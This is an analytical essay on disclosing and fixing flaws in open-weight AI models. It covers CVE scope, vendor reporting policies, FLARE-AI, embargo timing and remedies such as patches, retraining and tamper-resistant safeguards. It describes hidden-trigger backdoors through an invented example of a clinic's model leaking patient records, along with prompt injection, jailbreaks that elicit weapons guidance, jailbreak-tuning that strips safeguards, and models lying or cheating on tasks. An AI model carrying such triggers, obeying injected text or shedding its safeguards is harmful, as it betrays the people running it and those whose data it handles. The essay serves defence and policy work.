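A CVE number identifies a vulnerability but doesn't indicate how serious it is. The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily an attacker can exploit a vulnerability and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS suits a bug in loading code much better than a flaw in a model's behaviour. An offensive or biased answer may affect none of the three. A hidden trigger can affect all of them, but the severity depends on what the product can do, as in the clinic example. The releaser would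 have to score the model without knowing which products contain it.

### What AI companies accept

Companies decide for themselves which reports to accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the practice of 264 AI vendors, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They took the vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI categories and checked each vendor for a security contact file, a page on a bug-bounty platform or an online policy.

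Piao and colleagues found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors (36%), not even an email address. The other 168 had at least a contact, but only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks. The researchers divided the relevant text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages to check the method. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them then labelled the rest.

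The table shows how often the policies that mention each type of flaw accept reports about it.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 | 27% |
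| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

The study's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but its count of one inclusion and six exclusions gives 14%. The percentages are also based on very few vendors. The 27% for jailbreaking represents three vendors that explicitly accept such reports, about 1% of the whole sample.

When explaining why they excluded some flaws, eight vendors said they wanted a demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five mentioned problems that nobody could reliably reproduce. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that such issues cannot "be fixed directly".

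Vendors that address AI generally accept reports of ordinary security breaches, such as one customer gaining access to another's data, but they are much more selective about reports of what a model says. This doesn't prove that the selectivity is right, because many of these policies set out what a company will pay for, and companies have an interest in paying for less. Companies may also handle problems that their policies exclude or don't mention. Eight vendors take AI reports through a separate, unpaid route. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it has fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code.

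The study provides little evidence about open-weight releasers. It does not separate vendors that publish weights from those that only sell access, and Gartner's product lists would miss most university labs and individuals. The policies also mostly concern services. Among the nine vendors that most actively invite AI reports, Piao and colleagues counted 14 references to AI products or services and four to source code or model files.

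Some of the results would not carry over to open weights, since nobody needs to extract a model that is free to download. Flaws should be easier to reproduce, because the researcher and the releaser can run the same files with the same settings, whereas an online service may change between the report and the test. Google's point about a user's own session is stronger for open weights, because the user may own the whole computer.

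### The case for a narrow definition

Those who favour a narrow definition count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it breaches an ordinary security goal. They argue that misuse is inherent in any general-purpose tool. Piao and colleagues compare models to spell-checkers, whose makers are not expected to block spelling corrections in abusive messages.

NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models itself, proposes two tests for whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users identify and remedy it. NVIDIA thinks almost no attack on a model passes both tests. It compares models to databases. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database as a command, the fault is in the website, because the database did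 what it was designed to do.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Databases give programmers a reliable way to separate commands from data, so a website that fails to use it is clearly at fault. Language models have no equally reliable method, so even a careful integrator can be exposed. NVIDIA also leaves out the part of the CVE definition about violating a security policy, which could cover some behaviour that a releaser has promised to prevent.

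The claim that models cannot be fixed is an even weaker reason to exclude a flaw. Under the CVE rules, issuers are supposed to assign a number whether or not a fix exists. A flaw with no fix should still count as a vulnerability, though the lack of a fix should affect what the releaser has to do about it.

### The case for a broad definition

The opposing argument is that a process limited to security bugs misses much of the harm models do. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a version of the proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure, describes a hypothetical model that its vendor calls unbiased and that an independent auditor has checked. Someone later discovers that the model is biased against a group the auditor did not examine. This is not a vulnerability, because there is no attacker, but the people affected need to know and the vendor needs a chance to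 correct it.

Piao and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a security-only process would miss. They examined 320 reported incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports on such problems. Categories that cover security attacks and models' lack of capability or robustness made up 29%. These shares probably exaggerate the gap between the two groups, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a false or offensive answer than a hidden theft of data. The figures support the claim that security bugs are only part of the problem, but they do not measure how much harm each category caused.

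A broad definition also makes triage harder. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that people expect models to make mistakes. A single email missed by a spam filter is not a flaw worth reporting, but a simple, repeatable way to get past the filter may be. Reports of bias are even harder to judge, because a researcher may have picked unrepresentative examples and an outsider may be unable to check.

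A reader can accept much of both arguments. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* agrees that attacks such as data poisoning fall outside the traditional catalogue, but concludes that a better system is needed for sharing information about them. It is harder to decide which flaws should trigger a legal duty to repair.

### How the definition changes the size of the duty

Under a narrow definition, a releaser would handle bugs in its loading code, unsafe file formats and perhaps confirmed hidden triggers. It would receive few valid reports and could resolve most of them with ordinary code changes. Integrators would be responsible for planted instructions and for jailbreaks that expose their customers' data. But an integrator that discovered a serious flaw in the model's behaviour would have no right to an answer from the releaser, the only party able to investigate the model's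 training.

If releasers had a manufacturer's duties and every workable jailbreak counted as a vulnerability, a company that knew of one could not lawfully release its model. Part I of Annex I requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market, if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Under Article 13(6), an integrator that found a jailbreak in the model inside its product would also have to report it to the releaser and remedy it in the product, and hundreds of integrators might report the same one.

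People can also reword a jailbreak endlessly, so a releaser would never finish its work if it counted each wording as a separate vulnerability, and could never close the case if it counted them all as one. Vulnerability reporting systems are already under strain. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), GitHub had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August 2026, and CISA was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time. Participants at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July complained of duplicates and false positives in AI-generated reports, and said that open-source maintainers with few resources were absorbing much of the extra work.

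The definition of a vulnerability can be broader if the releaser's duty is lighter. A releaser that only has to acknowledge reports and publish warnings could accept reports about bias, jailbreaks and susceptibility to planted instructions, and group similar ones into a single notice. A duty to repair needs a narrower definition. It could reasonably be limited to flaws in the released files or weights that are specific to that model and let an outsider use it against the person running it. This would include faulty loading code and hidden triggers, but not jailbreaks on a user's own machine or safeguards that the user removes. Integrators would normally be responsible for handling planted instructions.

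## Where reports about a released model should go

Even a duty limited to faulty loading code and hidden triggers achieves little if researchers who find these problems have nobody to tell. A researcher who finds a bug in curl reports it on one private page. It is much less obvious where to report a problem with an open-weight model, because the big releasers built their reporting channels mainly for their online services.

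### What releasers offer today

OpenAI, which published gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, has several channels for reports. For ordinary security bugs, its contact file lists an email address and a page on Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty platform. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes. The policy probably covers bugs in code shipped with the gpt-oss weights, though it does not mention these models. It excludes model behaviour, including jailbreaks.

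In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, for safety problems in its products. It accepts reports of prompt injection if an outsider's text can hijack a victim's agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are again out of scope. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, provided there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A hidden trigger in published weights could easily lead directly to user harm but have no such steps, in which case the exception would not cover it.

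OpenAI also pays for some jailbreaks that yield biological-weapons information. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and after a cut-off date OpenAI accepts reports only on GPT-5.6, which it runs on its own servers. The nearest thing to a reporting channel for gpt-oss was a competition, which doesn't help someone who discovers a trigger a year later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI invited participants to submit up to five flaws each in gpt-oss-20b, such as lying or cheating on tasks, with reproducible evidence.

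Google directs concerns about its models' output to the feedback buttons in its products because the buttons also record the user's context and the model version (*How we're securing the AI frontier*). But someone who runs Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, on a laptop has no such button. Accounts differ on what Google's reward programme for AI flaws covers. SecurityWeek reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, while Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that it accepts three of the four types of prompt attack that Google defines and sends only content violations elsewhere.

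Google has a private form for reporting vulnerabilities in its open-source software. Under the security policy of protobuf, a Google library for storing and exchanging data, Google responds within five working days. Rewards for reports are less dependable. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source reward programme after a surge of invalid, AI-generated ones.

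Of the three lists, only Meta's was written for a downloadable model. The Llama 3 use policy lists a GitHub page for problems with the model, a form for risky output, Meta's bug-bounty site for security concerns, and an email address for violations of the policy. The bounty covers privacy and security flaws in Meta's language models, such as the extraction of training data. A researcher who finds a hidden trigger would still have to guess which channel to use. A trigger is a problem with the model, so it could go on the GitHub page, but that page is public and attackers could read the report as soon as Meta could. The bug-bounty site is the better choice because it is private.

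| Releaser | Security contact | Model behaviour | Response time | Legal protection for researchers | Published advisories | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Bugcrowd page and email address | Jailbreaks excluded; some hijacking of OpenAI's own agents accepted | Aims for 3 business days | None stated in the CVE policy; separate disclosure policy not checked | Yes, for distributed software | November 2025 and March 2026; contact file undated |
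| Google (Gemma) | Private form for open-source software; no policy found for Gemma | Feedback buttons in Google's products; some prompt attacks accepted | 5 working days for protobuf; none found for Gemma | Not checked | On GitHub for protobuf; not checked for Gemma | January 2026 for the reward programme; otherwise undated |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Bug-bounty site | Public GitHub page and output form; jailbreaks excluded from the bounty | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Undated policies; August 2026 for jailbreaks |
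| Mistral, IBM, NVIDIA, Ai2, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |

A company may or may not offer an item marked "not checked." The three companies with entries are among the richest releasers, so their entries give little indication of what university labs or individuals offer. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no reporting channel.

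### Jailbreaks without a safe route

Researchers have complained for some time that existing reporting channels don't work for flaws in a model's behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that someone who discovers a powerful jailbreak often has no safe way to report it. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with a concrete way to report one, and that for weapons-related jailbreaks both require an NDA that forbids disclosure without the company's consent. Anthropic's NDA also covers jailbreaks it has already resolved. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

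Providing an address for reports is not enough. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the email address that the company gives for such issues and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may prefer not to answer, since legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. If so, a legal duty to acknowledge reports would remove the advantage of not answering.

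Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both authors have a professional interest in better access. They also describe a counterexample, so restrictive terms are evidently a choice. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that elicit help with cyberattacks from its Fable 5 model is open to anyone and requires no NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies.

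Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument applies only partly to open weights, because it concerns models that companies run themselves and assumes that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows of it. Google disputes that assumption even for its own services, saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That does not help with copies of a model that people run themselves.

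The legal position of researchers also differs. Testing an online service for harmful output can breach its terms of use, and the company can close the researcher's account. A researcher with a downloaded copy needs no account and does not access anyone else's computer, but may still be at risk if the model's licence forbids the outputs needed as evidence.

In 2025, 34 experts proposed a broader remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which one of them summarised on the blog of Bugcrowd. They want a standard flaw report that identifies the system and gives the time, a description and the steps to reproduce the problem. They also want a "safe harbour", a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow published rules, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected and manage the timing of publication. Bugcrowd sells bug-bounty services,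 so it would profit from the bounties that the post also recommends. The case for a centre, with or without bounties, is that one flaw can affect several companies' models and no single company has much reason to warn the others.

### FLARE-AI and the single form

Shayne Longpre, who worked on the 2025 proposal, has since built part of this system with colleagues. Their open-source web form, FLARE-AI, is for reporting flaws in AI systems. Before designing it, they compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases.

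They found that only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers told competitors about shared flaws. The forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only Google and the US coordination centre CERT/CC asked whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first.

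Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted detail. To accommodate both, FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime. For everything else, the answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear, of which only six are compulsory.

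The form then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it or select recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and flaw databases. If the reporter has named a particular model, the form suggests its developer and other likely recipients, and sends the report to those the reporter approves. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so an attacker cannot steal a central collection of unfixed flaws. In the clinic example, one submission about the hidden trigger could reach the releaser and CERT/CC on the same day.

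It is too early to say how well this works. The evidence so far is from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they already knew about. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker responses. Recipients take part voluntarily. The experts came mostly from North America and Europe. Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face were represented, but no Chinese releaser was.

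The team does not cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning and leaves them to future work, a gap that matters especially for open weights. Developers told the team that most reporting forms record little more than a model's name, but that developers also need the version and how the user accessed it. For a downloaded model, a useful form would record the exact file, preferably with its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and whether anyone has compressed or fine-tuned the model. Without these details, the releaser may spend a week testing the wrong copy.

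### A serious flaw with no fix

Suppose the researcher in the clinic example has found the trigger in a model with thousands of downloaded copies and many fine-tuned descendants, and the releaser has no corrected version to offer.

The researcher should normally tell the releaser first, since only the releaser can search the training data and check whether its other models contain the same trigger. Because the releaser may have planted the trigger itself, it is safer to send the report to an independent coordinator at the same time, and to the coordinator alone if there are real grounds for suspicion. The report should go next to the people who can limit the damage, especially integrators, but nobody has a complete list of them. The releaser may know a few large ones, and the host can see which uploaded models name this one as their starting point. Neither will know about the clinic's supplier,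 which downloaded the files without telling anyone.

Even with no patch to prepare, an embargo still gives the releaser time to confirm the trigger, test popular descendants, and work out what integrators should do. Known integrators can block the phrase or remove the program's permission to send emails before the exploit becomes public. This work takes days or weeks, so there is little reason for the embargo to exceed the 45 days after which CERT/CC normally publishes a software vulnerability, fixed or not, and it could often be much shorter.

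Any request for confidentiality needs an end date. OpenAI asks people who report software vulnerabilities to keep the details private until there is "a solution or sufficient mitigation", and its CVE policy sets no maximum period. That is tolerable for software, which the company can normally repair. But under the same terms, a researcher who found a flaw in published weights could be asked to keep it private indefinitely.

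Whether publication does more good than harm depends mainly on what readers can do with the details. If a warning only names the affected versions and recommends having a person check each letter, the clinic's supplier can still add that check or switch models. But it needs the trigger phrase to filter incoming emails, and publishing the phrase would also let attackers use it. The releaser could therefore publish in two stages. The first notice would describe the trigger's effect and the precautions, and the releaser would privately send the phrase to integrators who could show that they used the model. It would publish the phrase after a short, fixed interval, because the list of verified integrators will always be incomplete and a secret shared with hundreds of companies rarely lasts.

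Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar distinction for jailbreaks. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. For open-weight models, only the set period is a reliable condition for disclosure.

Publishing the details of a jailbreak requires more caution than publishing those of a trigger. If a prompt gets an open-weight model to help with a chemical weapon, few integrators can use the exact wording to protect anyone, because the dangerous user will run a private copy. Publication would mostly help people who lack the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. The harm is smaller than with a closed model, because anyone able to fine-tune the weights could already get the same answers, but it is permanent because old copies stay vulnerable. The same prompt may also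 work on closed models, whose developers can still block it, so they should hear of it privately before anyone publishes even an outline.

A 24-hour reporting clock like the CRA's would run separately from all this. Assume the weights are a product and the releaser is their manufacturer. The researcher's report does not start the clock, because nobody is known to have exploited the trigger. The clock starts three weeks later, when the clinic's supplier sends the releaser logs showing that someone used the phrase to obtain patient records. The releaser can send the early warning and the fuller notification without a fix, since it only has to report what it knows. The final report is not due until a remedy is available, though a tested workaround may count as one.

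The supplier, as the manufacturer of the letter-writing program, would also have to report. It would probably report first, because exploitation shows up in its logs, not the releaser's. The releaser must also inform its users, and it can reach most of them only through a notice on the model's page.

To meet the deadline, a releaser with this duty would also need someone to check the inbox every day, or at least an address for urgent cases. Otherwise, a company that aims to acknowledge mail within three business days could receive the supplier's logs on a Friday and open them on Wednesday. It might argue that it became aware only on Wednesday, but accepting that argument would give companies a reason to read their mail slowly.

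In December 2025, the European Commission adopted detailed rules on when a national response team may hold back a notification from its counterparts in other countries. A delay makes sense when a patch is due next week, but an unfixable flaw has no patch to wait for, so holding back the notification mainly keeps clinics in other countries from hearing about the flaw.

### Three places to send a report

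The simplest arrangement is for each releaser to name a contact for reports. This requires few resources, and even volunteers manage it. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, take private reports through a GitHub feature, and their *SECURITY.md* file lists the risks they do not consider vulnerabilities. Google recommends the same kind of file to people who publish models and mentions prompt injection strategies as something to report there.

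A contact at the releaser also gets the report to the people who can investigate it. But it fails if the releaser has lost interest, disbanded its team or planted the flaw itself. It works poorly when a flaw affects ten companies' models, because the researcher has to find and complete ten forms. And a releaser has an incentive to play down reports about its own model.

Hosts could run the reporting channel instead. A "report a flaw" button beside the download link would be easy to find, and it would cover models from individuals who would never set up a contact of their own. The host could forward reports to the uploader, put a warning on the model's page, and alert people who had uploaded models derived from it. The host is also the natural place to send reports of deliberately malicious uploads.

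However, a host is badly placed to judge most other reports, because it did not train the models and would have to assess claims about an enormous number of them while knowing little about each. It also cannot reach copies that people obtained elsewhere. The CRA does not treat hosting alone as distribution, so a host that declined to help would not break any rule. Hosts are therefore better suited to passing on reports and displaying warnings than to deciding which reports are right.

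The third option is a shared coordinator. CERT/CC has filled this role for software since 1988. According to Longpre and colleagues, it accepts reports on any company's systems, permits anonymity, and can notify several vendors at once. Its reporting form is longer than most, with 13 required fields. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would go further by grading jailbreaks on a common standard, notifying governments and all affected developers at the same time, and publishing how long each developer took to respond.

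A coordinator is most valuable when the releaser is silent, suspect or only one of many affected. It also lets researchers avoid a direct dispute with a large company. Its weaknesses are capacity and authority. Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers had heard of bodies like CERT/CC, so the number of AI reports could grow a lot if more did. Coordinators are also used to handling software bugs, and would need specialists to judge whether a claimed trigger was real. CERT/CC cannot force a releaser to respond and can only publish without a response. That threat is weaker than usual when a flaw has no fix, because publication may hurt users more than the releaser.

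It is better to send reports to the releaser by default, and to a coordinator if that fails or if the flaw affects several developers' models. The host would then display any resulting warning. Sending every report to a coordinator first would waste its time on mistakes that a releaser could settle in an afternoon. A tool like FLARE-AI could spare researchers most of this process by letting them fill in one form.

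### The smallest duty that would work

A releaser's role can be small. It should publish a private address for reports on the model's page and in the folder with the weights, so that copies of the model include it. Beside the address, it should state which flaws it accepts reports about, including at least hidden triggers and other flaws that let an outsider make the model act against the person running it. A person, not an automatic reply, should acknowledge each report within about five working days, the time Google's protobuf policy allows.

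If the releaser confirms a serious flaw, it should post a notice on the model's page within 45 days, whether or not it has a fix. The notice should identify the affected versions and say what users can do. The releaser should not require a reporter to stay silent after that deadline, and before then it should let them tell a coordinator or another affected developer. If the releaser stops reading reports, it should say so on the same page and name a coordinator that will take them.

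All of these parts are needed to get a warning from the researcher to the clinic. Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI shows that an address is of little use when nobody has to reply. If the releaser acknowledged a report but published no notice, the clinic's supplier would still not know about the flaw. Without the time limit, a releaser that could not fix its model could keep the flaw secret indefinitely. A bounty, a severity score or an appeals panel would improve the process, but the warning could reach the clinic without them.

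## Whether a released model can be fixed, and whether fixes reach users

Warning the clinic's supplier about the trigger in its model does not remove the trigger. The releaser could correct a fault in a loading script in an afternoon, but removing a behaviour from the weights is much harder and may fail after weeks of work. Either way, the correction then has to reach copies that other people control.

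A company that runs its own model has more control over it than one that releases the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company could reverse, with gpt-oss-120b, which it cannot recall. A company that runs its own model can also force users to move to a newer one by shutting down the old one. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

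### The possible remedies

There are seven main remedies. The times and costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Flaws it can cure | Who must act | Time and cost | How surely it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a bad file or loading program | Bugs and unsafe formats around the weights | The releaser or the program's maintainers, then users | Hours to days; cheap | Very reliable once installed |
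| Filter what goes in or comes out | Known triggers; some planted instructions and jailbreaks | Whoever runs the model | Hours to days; cheap | Good against an exact phrase, weaker against rewording |
| Issue a small add-on to the weights | Toxic, biased or harmful replies; unproven for triggers | The releaser, then users | Hours of training for a small model | Partial |
| Train further and re-release | The same, and perhaps a known trigger | The releaser, then users | Hours to weeks | Uncertain; may only hide the flaw |
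| Unlearning | Specific dangerous knowledge or behaviour | The releaser, then users | Hours to weeks | Uncertain; further training can undo it |
| Retrain from scratch | Triggers and dangerous knowledge, if the releaser removes their source | The releaser, then users | Days to months; up to tens of millions of dollars | The surest, but no cure for jailbreaks in general |
| Withdraw the model from hosts | None | The releaser or the host | Minutes | Stops new downloads from that page only |

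Faults in the files need only ordinary software repairs, such as correcting a loading script or converting the weights to a safer format. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends other software security practices, such as signing files and loading models in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. A signature lets users check that a replacement file came from the releaser.

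A filter is the quickest defence against a known trigger. The clinic's supplier could block the phrase the day it learned of it, although an attacker might find a variant that also works. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to publish with the weights. They also consider them trivial for anyone with the model to switch off, though the supplier has no reason to switch this one off.

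The closest thing to a software patch is a small file that changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained one that adds 50 "virtual tokens", strings of numbers that correspond to no word, in front of whatever the user types. They first trained these numbers to make the model imitate a safer model's replies, then to make it more likely to give those replies than its own. For Llama-2-7B, the training took 1.7 hours and produced a 4.71-megabyte file, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

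The patch was tested on prompts known to provoke toxic text. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a prompt counted as a failure if even one answer was toxic. The failure rate fell from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama-3-8B, but both models wrote somewhat less fluently afterwards. In another experiment on Llama-2-7B, 43% of prompts still failed with the toxicity patch, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even for one model.

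Patches also combine badly. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity patch with one against gender bias, every toxicity prompt failed again. With their best method, which trained a single patch on both problems in turn, 58% still failed. A releaser would therefore have to retrain and retest the whole patch for each new report, rather than issue separate patches for users to collect as they do with software. The experiments did not cover hidden triggers, and the method needs a safer model to imitate.

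The releaser could instead train the model further and publish new weights. In the clinic case, it would train the model on many emails containing the phrase until the model handled them normally. Unlearning, a related method, tries to remove a particular ability or piece of knowledge from a model. Zingg and colleagues report that such lightweight methods are unreliable and sometimes only make the vulnerability harder to detect. A tester who tried only the reported phrase might then conclude that the model was fixed when a slightly different phrase still worked.

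Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch gives certainty that a vulnerability is gone. Even retraining removes a trigger only if the releaser finds the poisoned documents and leaves them out of the training data. Retraining may never rule out unsafe answers entirely, because models generate new text by design.

The cost of retraining depends heavily on the model's size. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A model with seven billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens, needs about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. A thousand chips could train it in 58 hours, for about $117,000. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would occupy 16,000 chips for 69 days and cost about $53 million. A company could plausibly retrain the small model after a serious report, but it would more likely save a correction to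 the large one for its next model.

Withdrawing a flawed model stops new users from downloading it from its release page, but doesn't fix it. Withdrawal also breaks programs that fetch the files each time they start, which at least alerts their owners. The releaser should remove the files but leave the page up, because users will look there for the warning.

### Safeguards that resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that keep working after someone changes the weights, but the best recent evidence on whether this is possible is discouraging. With such safeguards, a releaser could publish a model without expecting users to strip out its safety training within days.

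*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. The attacks ranged from fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards by accident, to "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model on harmful requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. For each attack on each model, *TamperBench* tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the attacker might end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is too damaged to be useful.

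Each reply to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. These scores are worst cases from a long search, so they show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than what a casual one would manage at the first attempt.

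Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review by Casper's group, which found that papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. The best defences held for only several hundred steps when other teams tested them. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make removing one take more work.

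Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because fine-tuning has less to bring back if the model never learned the subject. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One filtering method used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. *TamperBench* mainly measures whether models refuse, so its poor results are not evidence against filtering. Filtering the data of an already public model, however, means retraining it from scratch.

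### Why correcting the original leaves other copies unchanged

Zingg and colleagues observe that models have no established way to deliver a patch, unlike other software, which has app stores and automatic updaters. Some models run on computers with no internet connection, whose owners may not even hear that a patch exists.

Fixes are also hard to apply to copies that people have altered. Suppose a weight in the original model is 0.50, and a company's fine-tuning raises it to 0.53. If the releaser then corrects the original to 0.42, the company's separate file still contains 0.53. A compressed copy that rounds to one decimal place still contains 0.5, and an exact copy on another site still contains 0.50. The company could apply the same change to its own weight and get 0.45, but a model's billions of weights work together, so nobody can be sure that the two changes combined will behave as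 intended. It is safer to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and then repeat all the tests.

Companies that fine-tune with an adapter can apply the fix more easily, because the adapter stores only the change, here +0.03, and they can load it on top of the corrected model. They still have to test the combination, because they trained the adapter for the old weights.

How many users would get a correction depends on everyone in the chain. In this invented example, 10,000 copies of the clinic's model are in use when the releaser publishes a fix:

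| Kind of copy | Copies in use | Share whose uploader publishes a corrected version | Share of those users who switch | Copies corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from the releaser's page | 4,000 | 100% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Compressed by someone else | 3,000 | 60% | 50% | 900 |
| Fine-tuned by someone else | 2,500 | 10% | 50% | 125 |
| Mirrored on another site | 500 | 0% | – | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 3,025 |

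About 30% of the copies end up corrected. Even if every direct user switched, the number of corrected copies would rise only to 5,025, because the releaser cannot make the other uploaders act. Compressing a model again is quick and mechanical, so the releaser could do much of the uploaders' work itself by publishing corrected compressed versions on the same day.

A releaser might also be able to repair other people's fine-tuned copies. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared how a safety-trained model responds internally to different kinds of prompt, and turned the difference into a small add-on for models fine-tuned from it. They tested it on eight public models related to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On average, these models scored 4.2 points below Meta's own across four measures: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless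 questions, and general ability. The add-on recovered 2.3 points, about 55% of the loss. On a family of Qwen models it recovered about 36%, and gains in safety came with a greater loss of usefulness.

This is evidence that one file can help many descendant models whose makers have done nothing. But the add-on restores lost refusals, which is a different task from removing a hidden trigger. Han and Takahashi do not claim that it withstands attackers who adapt to it, and each user must still find and load it.

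### What happens to updates in practice

Nobody seems to have tracked a security fix for a model from the fix's publication to the products that use the model. The available studies measure parts of this process, and most of them suggest that updates spread slowly.

Users may not know that a new version exists. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models on the platform, all derived from 299 originals. They found 148 ways of naming models and no official system of version numbers. For about 41% of changes to the weight files, neither the model's name nor its documentation reflected the change. A clinic supplier checking whether it ran the flawed version might have only the files themselves to compare.

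Releasers can also be slow to update their own pages. Many develop a model's code on GitHub and keep the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) studied 325 families of models and found that changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. Some improvements and fixes never appeared there. The researchers matched activity by date and did not trace individual fixes, so they consider the true gap larger.

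For a fix to reach users, integrators also have to switch to the fixed model. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 310 open-source projects that use published models, comparing each release with the next for changes to models and ordinary software libraries. Across 2,814 pairs of releases, projects changed a library in 38.1% of pairs but a model in only 14.4%. About 39% of library changes were updates to another version of the same library, whereas 89% of model changes added a new model and only 3% replaced one model with another.

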